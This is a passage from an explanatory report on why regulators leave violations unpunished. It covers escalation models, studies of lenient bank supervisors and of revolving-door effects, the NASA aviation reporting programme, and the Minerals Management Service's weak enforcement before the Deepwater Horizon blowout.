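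Adding steps also gives a firm more chances to delay. If every step takes six months, the restaurant in the example keeps its licence for two and a half years. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that delay can be profitable when enforcement is a negotiation. They argue that penalties and inspections should increase with each refusal, so that waiting costs the firm more than it saves.

Starting with the mildest penalty is also dangerous if one violation could kill many people before the inspector's next visit. Ayres and Braithwaite describe responsive regulation as an attitude that regulators must adapt to their circumstances, which allows them to skip steps. The suspension of the Jarratt liverwurst line on the day of the positive *Listeria* test skipped steps in this way.

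Some agencies that lack severe penalties rely on bluffing. Ayres and Braithwaite describe Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors, whose prosecutions led to trivial fines. The inspectors emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court and tried to make enforcement look unstoppable. A single firm willing to fight a case in public could have exposed the bluff. An agency's own leaders can also undermine it. The chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal risked doing so in 1987 when he called the tribunal a toothless tiger because of gaps in its legislation.

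### Harrington's model

Winston Harrington's 1988 model addresses why many firms comply with pollution rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. The regulator in the model sorts firms into two groups based on their records. Firms in the good-record group face few inspections and low fines, but any firm caught violating moves to the bad-record group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. It can return only if an inspector finds it complying.

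Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, assign numbers to the model. The good-record group has a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the bad-record group has a 50% chance and a fine of 300. If compliance costs 200 per round, a firm in the bad-record group that considered only the current round would violate, because the expected fine is only 150.

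A firm in the bad-record group that looks ahead may comply in order to leave the group. If an inspector finds it complying, it has a 90% chance of returning to the good-record group, where violating costs only 10 per round on average. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a firm that starts in the bad-record group faces a total expected cost of 1,500 if it always violates. The total is about 877 if it complies whenever it is in the bad-record group and violates whenever it is in the good-record group. Economists call this extra incentive to comply leverage. It disappears if the chance of returning after a clean inspection is only 10%, because complying in the bad-record group then raises the total to about 1,737, more than the cost of always violating.

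In the long run, the firm with the 90% chance complies in about 31% of rounds, although compliance costs 200 and its fines average only about 7 per round. An outsider comparing the two amounts would expect no compliance at all. Still, the regulator succeeds only partly, because the firm complies while under close watch and violates whenever its record is good. Only firms with compliance costs below 10 comply all the time.

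Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University. With a compliance cost of 200, students in the bad-record group violated 37% of the time when they had a good chance of escaping the group and 49% when they had a poor one. The model predicted 0% and 100%. A better chance of escape therefore reduced violations, but by much less than predicted. Much of the compliance had another cause, since students complied half the time even when violating was cheaper. The researchers attributed the gap to imperfect decision-making, because students made fewer mistakes when mistakes were expensive.

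Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objected that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known. These results do not necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator is uncertain about their costs.

Evidence from real plants suggests that escalation can still be valuable when costs differ. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies enforcement of the US Clean Air Act, under which repeat offenders can become "high priority violators" and face closer scrutiny and larger fines. An earlier version of the study describes a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011 after a leak. Its fine for another release the next year was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery left the status in 2013 after investing in pollution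 control.

The study used more than 2.3 million quarterly records of plants from 2007 to 2013 to estimate what investment, fines and the status itself cost different plants. It then simulated a system in which fines did not escalate. Pollution damage rose by 164% when total fines stayed the same, and keeping the damage constant required 519% more in fines. These effects are large, but they come from a model of how plants would respond, because the government never abolished escalation.

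### Telling escalation from forbearance

If escalation works as intended, most firms correct their problems before the agency reaches the higher steps, so a small number of sanctions does not by itself prove forbearance. Suppose two agencies each make 1,000 findings and impose 10 fines in a year. At the first, firms correct 985 findings after a conversation or a letter, and the agency imposes fines for 10 of the remaining 15. At the second, 500 findings remain uncorrected, and the agency imposes fines for 10 of them. The chance of a fine for an uncorrected finding is therefore 67% at the first agency and 2% at the second.

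An agency may leave a violation unpunished and uncorrected as part of a deliberate strategy. *Regulatory dealing* models an agency that tolerates violations in some contexts in return for better compliance in others. For instance, a company might clean up one plant more than the agency could have forced it to, on the understanding that the agency will overlook a problem at another. If other firms see only the overlooked problem, the bargain could still damage the agency's reputation.

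### Tests and criticisms of responsive regulation

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, pointed out that researchers had rarely tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole, although there was a good deal of evidence for its separate ideas. Testing it is hard partly because an agency could do well by one definition of "responsive" and badly by another. They distinguished a tit-for-tat version, in which the regulator matches its toughness to the firm's conduct, from a restorative justice version, which emphasises dialogue and repairing harm.

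Some of the evidence comes from Australia, where Parker and Nielsen's *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* surveyed 999 of the largest businesses about their systems for complying with competition and consumer law. In research on how businesses saw the regulator enforcing that law, Parker and Nielsen found that fear of the regulator had some influence on how firms managed compliance. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes. This supports the theory, although firms that already comply may be more inclined to call a regulator fair. Only a minority of businesses saw the regulator as responsive, so the theory may describe good enforcement better than what firms usually experience.

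Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that a regulator should consider not only whether a firm is cooperating but also how the firm works and thinks, the institutions around the regulator, how the regulator's different tools interact, and whether its programme is succeeding. They discuss a government department that deployed its inspectors inflexibly. Such an agency could follow the pyramid with every firm it visited and still miss the worst offenders. Ayres and Braithwaite can reply that they never offered a universal formula and wanted regulators to take account of industry structure and history. But the more factors a regulator responds to, the harder it is for a firm to predict what will happen if it ignores a finding.

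Poorer countries may be unable to afford a credible top sanction. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, concedes that severe sanctions are expensive and require a capable state. He suggests that weak regulators bring in other organisations as they escalate, and that the law let whistleblowers prosecute their own firms in return for 25% of the penalty. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, abandons the benign big gun as a general theory of social action, because nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds about twice as often as armed struggle. That finding is weak evidence about fines or licences, but it is a reason not to assume that a harsher last resort is always better.

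Discretion is a more serious problem for anyone worried about forbearance. The pyramid leaves officials to judge whether a firm is cooperating, which is probably one reason inspectors like it. An agency that does not intend to punish a firm can always claim it is still trying persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that close cooperation can lead to capture and corruption, and proposed giving public interest groups a formal role alongside the regulator and the firm. In a nursing home, for example, a residents' group with access to the inspection reports could ask why the same finding had brought a fourth warning letter instead of a fine.

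## Why regulators see problems and do not act

An inspector who sends a fourth warning letter instead of a fine may be short of time, unsure of winning an appeal, worried about the firm's workers or hoping for a job there. Outsiders usually see only the letter. The evidence supports several more ordinary explanations at least as well as the one outsiders often suspect, which is that the industry has captured the regulator.

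### Too few staff and too little proof

Imposing a sanction usually takes far more work than recording a problem. An inspector can note a damp floor in minutes, while a contested fine can occupy an agency's lawyers for years. In the inspection game, violations become more common as this enforcement cost rises.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has often blamed overwork for its missed cases. Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024), in *Wearing out the Watchdog*, found that SEC offices with larger backlogs were less likely to investigate a company that had restated its accounts. A restatement is a company's admission that its published figures were wrong, so the SEC had a warning. An office that never opens a case makes no finding of its own, but the company may learn much the same lesson as it would if the office had found a violation and left it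 unpunished.

Lawsuits make enforcement more expensive. Rose (2026) reports in *Suing the SEC* that the agency faces far more of them than it used to. If cost is why an agency holds back, it should be most lenient towards firms that can afford a long court fight, and become less lenient as its budget grows. It may also leave cases unresolved. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes SEC investigations that continue long after the target has answered the staff's proposed charges, without the agency bringing a case or deciding against one.

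A heavy burden of proof can delay sanctions even at a well-staffed agency. Bank examiners often have to judge the risk of a loss before it happens, when the best proof of that risk does not yet exist. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that from 2018 to 2021 its supervisors faced growing expectations to gather more evidence before considering action, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023). Staff also described pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to demonstrate due process. Where the burden of proof causes delay, examination files would probably show the same concern repeated, with more evidence each time and no penalty.

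Randal Quarles, who led the Fed's supervision in those years, disputes the review, which his successor oversaw. He said he had asked supervisors to be more transparent and respect due process, and denied telling them to lower standards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses*. Both accounts could be true, since an examiner who hears repeated calls for due process may decide a doubtful case isn't worth pursuing.

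Political pressure often works by changing the tone set by leadership. *Politics in Securities Enforcement* (2015) concludes that politics is largely irrelevant to individual SEC cases but influences the agency's broader enforcement choices. The evidence on individual cases is thin because the SEC publishes information only about the actions it files. An agency-wide fall in sanctions after a change of leadership, without a matching fall in findings, would be a sign of pressure from above.

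### Conflicting missions and fear of harm

Some agencies have a second job that becomes harder when they punish the companies they regulate. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress voted to split it up in 1974. The Minerals Management Service collected revenue from the offshore oil leases it policed. Such an agency can hold back without anyone being corrupt, because stopping production helps one part of the agency do its job and makes another part's job harder. One sign of this conflict would be leniency that increases when the industry's output matters most.

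Sanctions can also hurt bystanders. When the SEC fines a company for misleading its shareholders, those shareholders ultimately bear the cost. *SEC Monetary Penalties Speak Very Loudly, but What Do They Say?* recounts that a 2006 SEC policy therefore made the effect on injured shareholders one of two main considerations in setting penalties. Closing a bank or a factory more obviously harms customers and workers. The wish to spare bystanders is humane, but it gives the most protection to firms whose collapse would do the most harm.

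### State and federal supervisors at the same banks

It is hard to tell whether one regulator is more lenient than another, because they usually oversee different firms and some firms can choose their regulator. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided both problems by using a rule that makes state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same US banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule does not depend on a bank's condition, so federal examiners are no more likely than state ones to arrive during a bad year.

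The study covered 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern), and federal examiners rated the same bank about 0.1 points worse on average than state examiners did. Ratings seldom change, so this gap is about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating over time. The gap was widest for the quality of management, which leaves the most to an examiner's judgement. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades, so state examiners were undoing some of the federal examiners' strictness.

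Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans, held slightly more capital and earned lower returns, while their lending grew at about the same rate. Some of the changes began in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, evidently because banks knew the stricter supervisor was coming and prepared for it.

The gap between the two supervisors was also wider in states with more bank failures and in those whose banks had repaid less of their bailout money after the 2008 crisis. Among individual banks, a past gap one standard deviation larger was associated with about a 40% higher chance of later severe distress. This result held after the researchers accounted for a bank's earlier ratings and for banks that supervisors found hard to judge. They acknowledged that it does not prove leniency caused the distress.

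To find out why state supervisors were more lenient, the study compared the gap across states, years and banks.

| Difference, in standard deviations | Effect on the gap between state and federal ratings |
|---|---|
| State unemployment one higher | About 50% wider |
| House price growth one lower | About 20% wider |
| Bank size one larger | About 30% wider |
| Share of state examiners who later got jobs in finance one lower | About 25% wider |
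| Spending on examiner training one lower | About 10% wider |
| State corruption convictions one higher | No clear effect |

The unemployment result suggests that state supervisors were protecting the local economy. It also means they were most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. The effect of bank size is harder to interpret, because large banks employ more people and are more complicated to examine, but also pay higher fees to the state agencies that supervise them. Supervisors at first appeared more lenient in states where the legislature controlled their budget, a possible sign of political pressure, but that effect disappeared once the researchers included their other measures.

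The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), objected strongly to an early draft, arguing that state and federal examiners consult each other throughout, so their ratings are not independent. This describes the process fairly, but consultation should bring the ratings closer together, and the gap exists anyway. CSBS's better argument was that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate, because local examiners may know things that a national agency misses. The link with later distress only partly answers this objection. CSBS also conceded that regulators had not always pursued corrective action aggressively.

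The draft by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) attributed some of the differences between states to capture, a claim CSBS called unsubstantiated and insulting. The final version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, published in 2014, found no support for self-interest as an explanation, including the hope of a job in banking. States where many examiners moved into finance were tougher, the opposite of what would be expected if that hope made examiners lenient. However, the study also used those moves to measure examiners' skill. Skilled examiners may be both stricter and more employable, which could hide some favouritism towards future employers.

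### Relying on the firm's knowledge

State supervisors were less lenient where more of their examiners had over five years' experience, but the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Expertise may therefore matter more than headcount. An examiner who cannot follow a bank's calculations has to rely on the bank to explain them, and will find it hard to dispute the explanation. State supervisors were also less lenient with banks whose shares were publicly traded, perhaps because examiners could check their own judgment against share prices and credit ratings.

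The problem is greater where the technology is new or the firm does some of the checking itself. The US aviation regulator relied on a unit of Boeing employees for some of the checking, and AI regulators get much of their information from developers. Regulators that depend on firms in this way are likely to repeat the firm's data in their findings and adopt the deadlines it proposes. They may impose sanctions only after a whistleblower or journalist supplies other evidence.

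### Career ties and capture

The usual explanation of regulatory capture is that officials go easy on firms that used to employ them or might do so later. Makkai and Braithwaite tested this on Australian nursing home inspectors in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) and found three kinds of capture. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the difficulties homes had in meeting the standards, and some were not tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes, while those who wanted a job in the industry were more likely to identify or sympathise with it.

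None of this did much to explain how strictly inspectors enforced the rules. But stricter inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, so an agency could become more lenient even if no one there changed their mind.

Career ambitions can make officials stricter, since employers want lawyers who win difficult cases. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC trial lawyers in *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) and found that the overall evidence fitted this explanation. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, and in cases where the defence firm employed more former SEC lawyers. The study covered only cases that the SEC had already brought, whereas forbearance mostly happens earlier, when officials decide whether to bring a case.

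*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) examines the heads of 50 US federal agencies. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads who had worked in the private sector than under those who had not. The comparison adjusts for differences between agencies and years, but presidents don't choose agency heads at random, so other factors may explain some of the gap.

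Other studies do find leniency. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, found that 38% of US state insurance commissioners went to work in the industry after their term, and that these commissioners had been more lenient in office. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used a rule that bars federal officials above a certain salary from contacting their old agency for a year after they leave. At 35 agencies, an unusual number of staff earned just under that salary, and some had turned down promotions to stay there. These agencies issued fewer and less burdensome rules, and ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) adds that such regulators pursue fewer enforcement actions. The salary pattern is good evidence that officials care about outside jobs, but weaker evidence that this makes them lenient,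 because the agencies may differ in other ways.

The findings may conflict partly because the prospect of later employment in industry affects officials differently depending on their current job. A trial lawyer shows skill by winning in public, whereas an insurance commissioner can do a company a favour that few outsiders would notice. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) similarly argue in *Leave the Door Open?* that restrictions on officials' later employment should vary between agencies.

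Old loyalties can also affect what officials notice. SEC accountants are less likely to detect an error in a company's accounts if their own former employer audited those accounts, according to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. This happens even when the accountants have nothing to gain, and the effect fades with years at the agency. In the terms used earlier, this is a missed problem, but it looks similar to favouritism because particular officials are unusually easy on particular firms.

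### When holding back is defensible

Forbearance is sometimes the right choice. An agency may spend more on imposing a fine for a missing signature than the violation cost anyone else. If a firm is already repairing a serious fault, a penalty may add little, provided the inspector returns to check the repair. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994), a study of 410 Australian nursing homes, found that compliance improved more at homes where there was a perception of trust. Trust may have helped, or inspectors may have correctly picked out the homes that were going to improve.

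Leniency is most justified when punishment would stop people from reporting problems that inspectors could not find. Suppose pilots make 100 dangerous mistakes and inspectors would detect five. If a promise not to punish brings in reports of 40 more, the regulator gives up a few penalties and learns of 45 mistakes instead of five.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could ground them. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them.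 NASA removes the names and alerts the FAA and the industry to the hazards.

The FAA does not punish pilots on the basis of their reports to NASA, except when the reports involve accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty as long as the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not reveal a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

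NASA has received more than two million safety reports, though that number doesn't measure how many accidents they prevented. Pilots have an unusually strong reason to be honest, because unsafe flights endanger them too. A company that skips maintenance saves money, so leniency towards companies needs stricter conditions. The FAA's separate programme for companies requires them to stop a violation as soon as they discover it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for fuselage cracks on 46 jets, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for about another week. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine a year later, when a congressional committee was already investigating.

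## The Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. BP had hired the rig from its owner, Transocean, to drill a well called Macondo in nearly 5,000 feet of water. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days, in the largest marine spill in US history, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012).

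The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, oversaw the Deepwater Horizon rig. It leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their earnings there and inspected their equipment for safety, missions that clearly conflicted. It fined companies for very few of the violations it found. This makes MMS an obvious case for testing whether leaving violations unpunished leads to disaster, but the evidence of forbearance is much stronger for the Gulf as a whole than for the Deepwater Horizon.

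### From inspection to penalty

MMS inspectors flew out to rigs and platforms by helicopter and worked from a list of possible violations, which had 827 entries by 2010. An inspector who found a violation issued an incident of non-compliance (INC), a written finding that the operator had broken a regulation or a term of its lease or permit. Each INC came with one of three responses, as the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) explains:

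1. A warning covered problems that posed no immediate danger, such as badly kept records. The operator had 14 days to report what it had done or would do about them.
2. A component shut-in required the operator to turn off a dangerous piece of equipment until it was repaired.
3. A facility shut-in stopped the whole rig or platform, because the faulty equipment could not be turned off separately without making the rest unsafe.

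To fine an operator, MMS had to open a civil penalty case, which it could do if a violation caused or threatened injury, death or environmental damage, or if the operator missed the deadline for correcting it. The inspector referred the violation, the district manager decided whether to pursue it, and a reviewing officer at the regional office set the amount. The timetable allowed 60 days to gather documents, 60 to decide whether to go ahead and 90 for the reviewing officer, followed by a meeting with the company and time to appeal. Cases from 2009 and 2010 took 13 months on average, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010), and the longest penalty phase took 57 months.

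Congress had raised the maximum fine from $10,000 to $20,000 per violation per day in 1990, and inflation adjustments had brought it to $35,000 by 2010. Because the limit applied per day, a momentary violation could cost the operator no more than $35,000 even if it killed someone, while one inspector recalled an $800,000 fine for a hazard that had lasted many days. Many operators spent between $500,000 and $1 million a day running a facility, so the maximum daily fine equaled 50 to 100 minutes of their running costs.

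### How often MMS punished violations

The Office of Inspector General gives these figures for 2009.

| Stage | Number in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Inspections | 4,892 |
| INCs issued | 2,298 |
| Facility shut-ins | 121 |
| INCs referred for a civil penalty | 87 |
| INCs that led to a collected penalty | 20 |
| Total collected | $919,000 |
| Documented follow-up inspections | 50 |

Smith (2013), a lawyer who advises offshore operators, reported in *Analyzing BSEE violation patterns* that MMS and its successors had resolved 532 penalty cases since September 1997, for a total of $25.9 million. He found that under 1% of inspections led to a civil penalty or criminal case. The 2009 figures give a rate of 0.4%. Most inspections find no violation, however, so the share of violations punished is more informative. GAO found that from January 2000 to September 2011, MMS and its successor fined operators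 for 5% of violations on drilling rigs and 2% of those on production platforms. The fines totaled about $18 million.

The agency's table, BOEMRE's *2010 Civil/Criminal Penalties*, lists 26 cases and $2,073,000 in payments. Four cases account for two thirds of the money, and the median penalty was $25,000. Seven months after the blowout, BP paid $30,000 because a worker without fall protection had fallen and been injured in November 2009, in an operation involving Transocean.

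Dividing the $919,000 in fines collected in 2009 by the number of incidents of noncompliance (INCs) issued that year gives an expected fine of $400 per violation. The figure is rough, since many of those payments were for violations in earlier years, but a fine that small seems very unlikely to change an oil company's maintenance schedule.

Besides issuing fines, MMS could order operators to shut down equipment, which also costs them money. GAO found that about half of all incidents of noncompliance (INCs) included an order to shut down a component or a whole facility, so counting only fines makes MMS look more lenient than it was. Some of these orders cost operators little, because they did not have to stop work if they fixed the fault while the inspector was still aboard. In 2009, MMS shut down 121 facilities, although 1,030 INCs were eligible for that response. The Safety Oversight Board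 thought further analysis was needed to tell whether more shutdowns would have been appropriate.

The agency was weakest at checking whether operators had corrected their violations. Its database had no correction date for 48% of incidents of noncompliance (INCs). Operators needed approval to restart equipment that had been shut down, and one inspector said some kept phoning MMS offices until they reached someone willing to give permission. One company received 1,171 INCs in five years. MMS could bar persistent offenders from operating a facility, but had used that power only once in recent years.

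### Inspectors and the pressure on them

The Gulf region had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities, or about 55 facilities each. It had the same number of inspectors in 1985, when 65 wells were producing in water deeper than 1,000 feet, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010). By 2009, there were 602 such wells. Scholz gave a higher figure of 77 sites per inspector for the Food and Drug Administration's food division, but offshore inspectors, unlike food inspectors, need a helicopter and good weather to reach their sites.

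The agency's small Pacific office had five inspectors for 23 facilities, and 92% of its inspections were unannounced, compared with under 3% in the Gulf. Surprise seems to help inspectors find violations. GAO reported that 45% of unannounced platform inspections in the Gulf found violations, compared with 28% of announced ones, although inspectors may have chosen to surprise operators they already suspected.

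Inspectors told the Safety Oversight Board that workers would try to talk them out of issuing an Incident of Noncompliance (INC) with remarks such as "there goes my bonus". One new inspector issued several INCs on his first day on a platform, and the company complained about his behaviour before he got back to the office. Operators could also ask a district manager to withdraw an INC, and some inspectors felt that managers gave companies the benefit of the doubt. Between 2000 and 2011, district managers agreed with only 56% of inspectors' recommendations for a penalty, though a fine usually followed when they did agree.

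### The 1999 audit

The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General had described much of this a decade earlier in *Offshore Civil Penalties Program, Minerals Management Service* (1999), which covered the Gulf in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. Inspectors made 73,478 inspections in that period and issued 32,388 incidents of noncompliance (INCs), and 143 cases reached the reviewing officers. Even among the 304 INCs for safety devices that operators had bypassed or blocked without a valid reason, only 107 went forward.

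The auditors interviewed 27 inspectors and supervisors. Three said they would not refer a violation for a penalty, and another seven, each with at least 15 years' experience, had never done so. Some thought fines were too harsh and preferred shut-ins. Others said they lacked training in preparing a case.

In a 1995 case, the New Orleans office referred an operator for bypassing safety equipment seven times. The operator had at least 46 earlier violations at the same facility in three years, and the office accused it of "total disregard for the regulations". The reviewing officer nevertheless assessed every fine in the mildest category, for a total of $50,000, explaining that this was the operator's first penalty case. MMS had not fined the operator for the earlier violations, and the officer then treated its lack of previous penalties as a reason to fine it less.

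MMS accepted all four of the audit's recommendations but complained that the auditors had overlooked improvements it had made since 1995. It trained inspectors in every district, rewrote its guidebook and scheduled quarterly meetings to discuss which violations to refer. Referrals rose by 78 in fiscal 1998, mostly in New Orleans. The improvement partly lasted. Inspectors referred nearly 4% of INCs in 2009, while only 0.4% had reached the reviewing officers in the 1990s, though the two figures may count different stages of the process. But Smith found that penalty cases fell from about 45 a year in 1998–2002 to 28 a year in 2008–12, while the average penalty rose from $34,000 to $66,000. In 2010 the inspector general again reported thin documentation from inspectors and weak support from managers.

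### What MMS knew about blowouts

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of a well. Its last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well if oil and gas surge upwards. Between 2001 and 2004, MMS received a series of reports that raised doubts about blowout preventers, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The first recommended two blind shear rams on every deepwater preventer, in case one failed. Another, from December 2002, gave a "grim picture" of the chance that a ram would work in an emergency. A third raised doubts about the backup systems for triggering the preventer, and a fourth found that some rig operators had not considered what their rams would need to cut the pipe.

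MMS revised its drilling rules in 2003 but did not require a second blind shear ram. It did require operators to show in their permit applications that their ram could cut the pipe they were using. Frank Patton, the agency's drilling engineer for the New Orleans district, later testified that nobody had told him to look for this information. The Office of Inspector General also found that engineers had repeatedly let operators test their blind shear rams every 14 days instead of every seven, and could not tell whether the operators needed the extra time or merely found it convenient.

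The agency also left cementing to the industry. Drillers pump cement around the steel pipe lining a well to keep oil and gas from escaping past it. In 2000 MMS asked for comments on whether operators should keep choosing their own cementing methods. A committee representing 70 companies opposed detailed requirements, and the 2003 rules contained none. MMS said it would reconsider once an industry group finished writing guidelines. Investigators later identified a failed cement barrier as the central cause of the Macondo blowout, according to testimony in the Interior Department's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*.

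The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the memo, which especially criticized the Bush administration but also faulted decisions made under President Obama. According to the memo, MMS approved BP's drilling plan in April 2009 without a detailed environmental review of the site. On 15 April 2010, five days before the explosion, MMS approved a change to the well's design that left fewer barriers to gas.

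In its April 2007 environmental impact statement for a series of Gulf lease sales, including the one at which BP acquired the Macondo site, MMS called blowouts "rare events and of short duration". The Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ, 2010) summarised a Washington Post investigation that counted 23 blowouts in the Gulf in the five years to July 2010. That is rare for a region with thousands of wells, but frequent enough to justify examining the last line of defence carefully.

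### The rig's own record

Inspectors rarely cited the Deepwater Horizon. The Associated Press' *Federal inspections on oil rig not as claimed* lists six incidents of noncompliance (INCs) after the rig reached the Gulf in 2001. The most serious was in July 2002, when MMS shut the rig down because the crew had not done required pressure tests on parts of the blowout preventer. Two months later an inspector issued a warning about missing records of problems with the preventer. The last INC, in 2007, concerned electrical grounding. MMS officials said they had withdrawn it after an appeal because the equipment complied, but the Los Angeles Times' *Oil rig missed inspections, records show* (2010) reported that BP had contested it without success.

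MMS cited the Deepwater Horizon as a model of safety in 2009. *US Offshore Program* (2022), from Bud's Offshore Energy, reports that BP was a finalist for the agency's safety award and describes BP's record as excellent on production platforms but weaker on drilling.

The good record partly reflected how little MMS inspected. The agency aimed to inspect every active rig monthly, though the inspector general could find no written policy to that effect. It inspected the Deepwater Horizon 18 times in the 28 months before the explosion. Officials blamed the gaps on bad weather and the rig's moves between wells, but the rig had been working about 93% of the time since it began its first well in the Gulf. On each of the last three visits, inspectors stayed for two hours or less. Strickler reported in *BP Rig Missed 16 Inspections Before Explosion* that the inspector who made the final visit, on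 1 April 2010, went alone after four months of training.

BP knew more about the rig's problems than MMS did. Seven months before the explosion, BP's own auditors found 390 maintenance tasks that were more than a month overdue, including work on the blowout preventer, according to the Associated Press's *BP Audit Detailed Rig's Safety Flaws Before Disaster* (2010). Workers also told an outside investigator that gas had repeatedly surged up the well in the weeks before the blowout. MMS inspection reports mention one such surge, in October 2008, and none afterwards.

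### Sorting the failures

| Category | The rig and its well | The Gulf more widely |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate rule | No requirement for a second shear ram, no detailed rule on cementing | Rules that mostly treated deep and shallow water alike |
| No check | Missed monthly inspections | Few surprise visits and few follow-ups |
| Missed problem | Overdue maintenance and gas surges absent from inspection reports | Only 39% of inspectors thought their training sufficient |
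| Concealment | No clear evidence | Some operators stopped work while inspectors were aboard |
| Forbearance | Almost none on record | Few fines, even for operators with long records of violations |

It is hard to say whether MMS's response to the reports on blowout preventers was forbearance. MMS knew of a danger and did little about it, but an operator with a single shear ram was breaking no rule, so MMS had no violation to punish. MMS did require operators to prove that the ram could cut the pipe, and it could have refused a permit to an operator who failed to do so. Patton's testimony suggests that MMS failed to check for this proof rather than knowingly excusing its absence.

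### Was forbearance to blame?

The Deepwater Horizon did not have a long list of unpunished findings, and MMS had even shut it down over its blowout preventer. If forbearance contributed to the blowout, it was probably because BP and Transocean saw how MMS treated other operators and concluded that violations would cost little. They had some reason to think so, since Smith found that penalty cases against major oil companies fell from 69 in 1998–2002 to 10 in 2008–12. He also noted that the majors tend to have newer equipment and larger compliance staffs, so they may have broken fewer rules.

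Violations on platforms fell from 3,988 in 2000 to 2,130 in 2009, although falling credibility should also have led to more violations over time. The share of rig inspections that found a violation stayed between 5% and 10%. These figures are weak evidence of good behaviour, because they depend partly on how willing inspectors were to issue INCs. In 2009 the Lake Jackson office issued at least one INC in 38% of its inspections, compared with 15% at the Lake Charles office. Inspectors who issued many INCs reported more pressure from industry than those who issued few.

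There is stronger evidence that the rules and the inspectors' skills were inadequate. Shortly after the explosion, MMS inspected 30 deepwater rigs and told its inspectors to concentrate on the blowout preventers. *Deepwater Rigs Pass Inspections* (Van Ryan, 2010), a post for the oil industry's main trade association, reported that MMS issued one INC and three warnings, and took this as proof that the rigs were fit for work. But when new rules later required government engineers to study the preventers' design drawings, they found errors, and some operators took up to six months to submit corrected versions. GAO reports that the engineers at first lacked the expertise to read the drawings. Heavier fines for violations on the old checklist would not have exposed these errors.

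The weak-rules explanation has limits too. A joint investigation by the Coast Guard and the renamed MMS concluded in 2011 that the companies had broken many existing regulations. BSEE, the safety bureau that had since taken over inspections, issued INCs for the violations. Better rules alone would therefore not have been enough. But these findings came after the disaster, so they don't show that MMS had knowingly let the violations pass. WRI's *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) criticised the investigation for concentrating on the companies. The criticism is fair, because the agency was investigating an accident that happened under its own oversight.

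BP's incentives also count against the forbearance explanation. A blowout could cost the company billions of dollars, which should have worried it far more than a fine of $35,000 a day. BP probably took the risks it did because it thought a blowout was very unlikely. A skilled inspector might have changed that view by pointing out what was wrong with the well, even without a fine. Weak rules and untrained inspectors therefore probably mattered more on this rig than the failure to punish violations that inspectors found.

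### Enforcement after the reorganisation

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar abolished MMS in June 2010. A temporary bureau took over its work, and in October 2011 the department divided most of it between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing and exploration plans, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which reviews drilling permits and inspects rigs. A separate office collects the revenue.

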